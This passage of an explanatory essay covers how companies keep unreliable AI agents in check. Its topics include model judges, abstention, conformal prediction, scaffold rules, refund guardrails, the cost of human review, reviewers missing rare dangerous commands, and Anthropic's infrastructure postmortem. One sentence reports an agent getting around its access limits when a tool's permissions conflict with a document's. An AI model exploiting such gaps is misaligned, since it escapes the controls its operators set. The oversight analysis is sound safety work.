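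Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers in place of an answer key and found that these judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A developer who uses a model judge therefore needs people to mark some answers to find out how many errors the judge misses. Choosing a judge from a different company may help a little, but its errors still won't be independent of those of the model it judges.

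### Abstention and conformal prediction

A system that can't correct or detect all its errors can still avoid some by declining the cases it is likely to get wrong. The drawback is that someone else has to handle those cases, or they go unhandled.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests. It is right on 99% of the 600 it is most confident about, 80% of the next 300 and 40% of the last 100. If it handles everything, 12.6% of its results are wrong. If it declines the last 100, the error rate falls to 7.3%, and if it handles only the first 600, it falls to 1%. These reductions depend on discrimination, which is the agent's tendency to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent whose confidence had no connection with being right could decline 400 requests and still be wrong on 12.6% of the rest.

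The trade-off can be large for recent models. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, having Gemini 3 Pro abstain wherever its two answers disagreed reduced the share of questions it answered from about 99% to 70%, and the error rate among its answers from 28% to 13%. The remaining errors, about a third of the original number, were mistakes it made the same way twice, so comparing the two answers couldn't expose them.

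A high abstention rate is not by itself evidence that a system can identify the questions it would get wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of the same questions, but 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Developers usually choose a confidence threshold by trial and error, but a statistical method called conformal prediction sets one with a guarantee. For example, an agent might sort customers' requests into 20 categories by giving each category a probability. Its developers collect 999 past requests with known correct categories. They score each request as 1 minus the probability the agent gave the correct category, so a high score means the agent did badly. They then sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the threshold.

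When a new request arrives, the software keeps every category whose score is no higher than the threshold. The resulting set contains the correct category at least 90% of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the correct category's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the agent is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a bad agent produces larger sets, which are less useful.

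An operator could let the agent act when only one category remains and pass the other requests to a person. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, and the single-category sets may contain the correct category less often. If 40% of requests produce a single category, up to a quarter of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. To control the error rate among requests that the agent handles alone, developers have to measure that rate on labelled cases and use it to choose the threshold.

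The guarantee is also an average over kinds of request. The agent could miss the correct category on every request from a group that makes up 5% of customers and still meet the 90% guarantee, as long as it caught about 94.7% of the others. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing their probabilities. A new product or a change in who uses the service can break this assumption, and then the 90% no longer holds. The method is therefore poor protection against distribution shift, although it protects well against a badly chosen threshold.

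It is harder to apply to agents that write text or take many actions, because they don't choose from a fixed list of options. Developers can split an answer into separate claims and delete the least certain ones, but someone still has to label a set of earlier claims as true or false. The deletion also has to happen before the agent acts, since it can't retract a claim in an email it has already sent.

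### Rules that interrupt an agent

Some failures happen after an agent has done the hard part. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes a test in which an agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it responded and ended its run. The server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the grading program found no server running.

The researchers studied failed runs and wrote rules for the scaffold to apply in similar situations. If a task calls for a server that stays available and the agent tries to finish without starting it in a separate session and testing it again, the scaffold prompts the agent to do both. Another rule stops the agent from opening a damaged database for repair until it has made a complete copy. The rules don't contain solutions to the tasks, and the model's weights stay the same.

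Agarwal and Jain tested the rules on 87 command-line tasks with three versions of GPT-5.6, running each task twice with the rules and twice without. For Sol, the strongest version, the share of tasks that succeeded in both runs (pass^2) rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, while the share that succeeded at least once rose only from 86.2% to 87.4%. The rules therefore mostly helped Sol repeat what it could already do. They also raised its running costs by 48%, because its rules were broad and applied to 81 of the 87 tasks. The two cheaper versions had narrower rules, and their pass^2 rose less, by 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points, with little change in cost.

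With only two runs per task, some of the change in results was chance. Sol had succeeded in one of two runs on 19 tasks without the rules. With the rules, it succeeded twice on six of those tasks and failed twice on three. The researchers also ran the conditions on different dates and couldn't confirm that the provider had left the models unchanged.

A second experiment, on the mid-priced version, Terra, provides better evidence that the content of the rules matters. An agent might do better just because something interrupts it before it finishes, so the researchers compared the rules with a sham that interrupted at the same moments but gave only general advice to review the work. They also tried blanket instructions to verify or reconsider. The table covers the 14 tasks to which the rules applied, with two runs of each.

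| Condition | Successful runs out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 |
| Targeted rules | 17 |
| Sham interruption | 10 |
| Instruction to verify | 11 |
| Instruction to reconsider | 12 |

The gap between the rules and the sham was 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46. A separate significance test gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is promising but needs repeating with more tasks. Telling an agent to double-check its work, a common practice, did almost nothing here.

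With the rules, the agent took the intended precaution in 22 of the 24 runs that a program could classify, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. Only 12 of those 22 runs succeeded. In one task, the agent compared its program's output with the original's, as a rule required, but couldn't write a program that matched. The researchers dropped several broad rules during development because they were useless or harmful.

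Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies these rules, so they have a financial interest in the result. They have published the rules and the outcome of every run, which makes the figures easier to check. But they wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark. A company with different work would have to collect its own failures and write its own rules, and fewer of its failures might follow a recognisable pattern.

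### Training for consistency

Training can build consistency into the model, so the operator doesn't pay for extra answers or checks on every run. Standard reinforcement learning rewards each successful attempt, so raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. A developer who wants a high pass^8 could instead reward the model only when all eight attempts at a task succeed. If the success rate is p, the expected reward is p^8, and a small increase in p raises it by 8p^7 times as much. That multiplier is about 3.8 at 90% success and 0.06 at 50%, so training would concentrate on tasks the model already does fairly well. It would teach the model almost nothing about hard tasks, where eight successes in a row hardly ever happen. Ordinary post-training already shifts models in this direction, as tests by Oh and colleagues showed.

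Another approach uses voting during training. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority, without telling it which were right. This roughly tripled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems. The model learned to give in one attempt the answer that it had previously reached by a vote over many. Where the majority was wrong, the same reward would have made the model repeat the mistake more consistently. The size of the gain may also be due more to the model than to the method, since Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that the same model improved substantially on mathematics even when they rewarded its answers at random.

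Robots are a harder test because they can't undo a spill and try again from the same starting point. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a training method for its robot model π*0.6. The robot first learned from human demonstrations. It then practised on its own, while people took over to correct some of its mistakes and a second model estimated which actions had brought it closer to finishing. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

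A run of that length is much better evidence of reliability than a short video because it leaves time for spills, jams and misplaced cups to occur. It still covers only one machine in one setting. Gaining a single nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes more than three halvings of the failure rate.

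## Running a product on a model that sometimes fails

Many companies run products on models that fail on a noticeable share of tasks. They manage this mostly by building systems around the model that limit the damage from a failure and give people a chance to catch it.

### What teams do

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The table covers the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, and far fewer than 86 respondents answered some of them.

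| Survey answer | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes no more than 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| Another model judges outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |
| Core technical performance is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 |

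"Core technical performance" includes speed and scalability as well as reliability. The 38% is only 11 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 58%. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that makes tools for building agents, had a similar result. A third of its respondents named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into production, while 20% named slow responses.

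In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a sequence of steps set by developers. One AI agent for insurance, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Fifteen teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions.

The researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts and events about agents, and the main results cover only systems that had reached users. These results show what deployed agents have in common, but not whether short runs are why those agents reached users, because teams whose agents failed may have used the same limits.

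The interviews and survey date from 2025, but a smaller study found similar caution a year later. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), seven of 12 companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one went further. Individual programmers are often less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

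### Limiting what a failure can damage

Six of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed let their agents read data but not change anything. One agent investigates outages and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams use a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where the agent can make changes without affecting the live version. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as its user, but has found that the agent can get around those limits when a tool and a document have conflicting permissions.

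Suppose a shop's agent handles refund requests. It can look up orders, and it can ask a separate program to refund one. That program is ordinary code, and it pays only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The customer has logged in and the order belongs to that account. The program takes the account number from the login, so nothing the agent writes can change it.
2. The shop hasn't already refunded the order.
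3. The amount, which the program reads from the payment record, is no more than $200.
4. The payment would not take the day's automatic refunds above $5,000.

Requests that break either of the last two rules go to a member of staff.

The program also has to make retries safe. If the connection drops after the agent requests a refund, the agent may get no confirmation and request it again, even if the payment went through. The program therefore gives each order a single refund reference. A second request with the same reference returns the original result instead of paying again. The program can also hold each payment until the next morning so staff have time to cancel mistakes.

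These rules, like Replit's separation of development databases from live ones, apply whatever the model does. But the rules can't establish whether a vase arrived broken. If the agent handles 500 requests a day and wrongly pays 2% of them, the shop loses up to $2,000 a day. Even if it approved every request, the shop could lose no more than $5,000 a day.

The shop can also release the agent in stages. At first the agent only drafts decisions for staff. It then pays refunds under $20 to one customer in a hundred, and the shop widens both limits if the results are good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach, with humans making decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. Small stages produce evidence slowly, though. At five requests a day, the shop would need two months without a wrong decision to show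 that the agent succeeds 99% of the time.

### When human review pays

Reviewing a model's outputs saves time if checking them and fixing the bad ones takes less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 replies to customers and gets 95% of them right. Writing a reply by hand takes ten minutes, checking a draft takes two, and rewriting a bad one takes ten. The reviewer catches 80% of the 50 bad drafts and rewrites them, so 10 bad replies go out. Suppose also, as in the table, that each of those 10 takes five hours to put right later, and that people writing by hand make no mistakes.

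| | By hand | Agent with reviewer | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, checking and rewriting | 167 hours | 40 hours | 0 |
| Errors that go out | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Putting those errors right | 0 | 50 hours | 250 hours |
| Total | 167 hours | 90 hours | 250 hours |

The agent cuts the total by almost half when a reviewer checks its work, but using it without a reviewer is worse than having no agent. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) suggests reporting the break-even cost of an error, the working time saved divided by the number of extra errors. The reviewed agent saves 127 hours and lets through 10 extra errors, so it saves time overall as long as each extra error takes up less than 12.7 hours.

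Checking can also take longer than doing the work. Two participants in *Agentic AI in Industry* said that for complex or niche tasks they could write code faster than they could check and debug the agent's. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI said leading models could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures, the speedup from using GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

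Lijo also calculates how long a reviewer should keep looking. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while missing it wastes 600 minutes. If an error remains, another minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The chance falls to that level after about 12 minutes if the agent errs on 10% of outputs, and after about four if it errs on 2%.

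In this model, a better agent makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that go out until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below this threshold, a company would need to check 352 outputs in a row without finding an error. The calculation assumes that reviewers know the agent's error rate and search equally well however rare errors become, but there is good evidence against the second assumption.

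### Reviewers miss rare errors

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to take more care with what seemed to be real patients.

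*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. This bias was stronger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average effect may be too high.

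Anthropic ran a similar test of how people approve an agent's actions. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

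Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, people refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

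Reviewers with professional expertise miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the reviewer of the 1,000 replies caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, 35 of the 50 errors would go out. The total would rise from 90 hours to 211, which is more than writing every reply by hand would take. A more accurate agent might not help either. If it made 20 errors instead of 50, but the reviewer then caught only half of them, 10 would still go out.

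If reviewers approve every proposal as a formality, the agent is in practice working unsupervised. Companies can measure how well their reviewers check proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to test reviewers, with software that blocks those proposals before they take effect.

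Approval rates alone are a poor test of whether an agent can safely act without permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a rule that an agent may perform a type of action without asking once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, except for irreversible actions, which always need approval. The threshold comes from one practitioner's article, without supporting measurements. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, which would satisfy the rule, but testers also approved most of the dangerous commands.

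Laboratory attempts to make people more vigilant have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that improved detection of rare targets added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but it also caused more false alarms.

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to take a single action. They may reject plans partly because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't prove that they spot more errors. Checking only finished work isn't enough, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), because some errors don't show in the output. So people also need to approve or reject irreversible actions before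 the agent takes them.

A company can also send reviewers only the cases an agent is least confident about, a form of abstention. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 questions about patients' medical records, using half to choose each system's confidence threshold and half to test it. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case for review.

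No clinicians reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, so no combination of agent and reviewer could do better than 90%. If real reviewers are less accurate, the systems would need more review or might miss the target.

### Why small changes have wide effects

Test results and reviewers' catch rates describe one version of a system, and the next version may behave differently. Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Training adjusts a model's weights together, so the effect of each input depends on all the other inputs.

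Suppose a fraud detector uses a risk score from another team's model, and the score is always ten points too high. In training, the detector learns to adjust for the extra ten points. When the other team corrects its score, the detector still makes that adjustment and starts to miss fraud. The other team may not know that the detector uses its score.

Products built on language models can break when the model changes, because developers adapt their prompts and scaffolds to one model's habits. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe a team that had to keep running old models because newer ones broke its agents. A better average can also hide new failures. If a new model solves 930 of 1,000 test cases and the old one solved 900, it may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 30 new ones.

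After an update, testers also have to restart any count of failure-free runs, because the earlier runs no longer count as evidence. Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles. If only the grading changes, testers can often regrade saved runs instead.

Developers use regression tests to find what a change has broken. They keep a fixed set of cases, including past failures, and run them before each release. Because results vary from run to run, small declines in the success rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 430 independent runs of each version. For a fall from 95% to 94%, they need about 8,100.

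Operators can delay the problem by freezing a model version until they have tested its replacement, although the frozen version becomes outdated and maintaining several versions takes work. They also need to monitor the live system. The shop could track the share of refund requests its agent approves and how often staff reverse its decisions. A sudden jump in either would be a reason to investigate.

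### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, so freezing a model version would not have protected customers.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
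| A configuration error corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers, and obvious errors in code | Change reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | Late August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Change reversed from 4 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

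The third fault was a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding likely tokens. It had stayed hidden behind a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely token. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause of that error and removed the workaround, exposing the bug. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

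Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but neither step exposed the faults. The company blames noisy tests and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can hide a fault from a test that grades only the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A rough calculation shows why the first fault was hard to see. Suppose Claude succeeds on 90% of tasks normally and on 80% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate falls only to 89.92%. Detecting that drop by the standard used earlier would take more than two million graded runs before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two types of server directly would take about 200 runs on each. Sculley and colleagues had recommended measuring performance separately on different parts of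 a system's work for similar reasons.

Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding likely tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. User reports helped it isolate the faults, though at first it couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints.

### What the safeguards cost

Review and engineering can offset much of the labour an agent saves. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents that help maintain recommendation systems at Tencent, estimates three to six person-months for each new line of business, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. A company can spread this effort over a large volume of similar work, but it may be too much for a task that comes up only a few times a year.

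Delay is often acceptable. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 66% of respondents said their agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. The other five needed immediate responses. A voice agent, for instance, can't wait for a person to approve each sentence.

Restrictions also prevent some useful work. An agent that stops for approval every ten steps can't finish a long project overnight. Sandboxes avoid many of these interruptions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone has to configure each new capability. Among Anthropic's business customers, programmers who let a classifier approve actions submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. The most productive programmers may have been the first to switch, so the difference doesn't show how much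 approval requests slowed people down.

Despite these drawbacks, an agent can be worth using with human review even if it fails too often to run unattended. In the example of the 1,000 replies, removing the reviewer would save time only if the agent's error rate fell from 5% to below about 0.9%, or if each error took less than an hour to fix.
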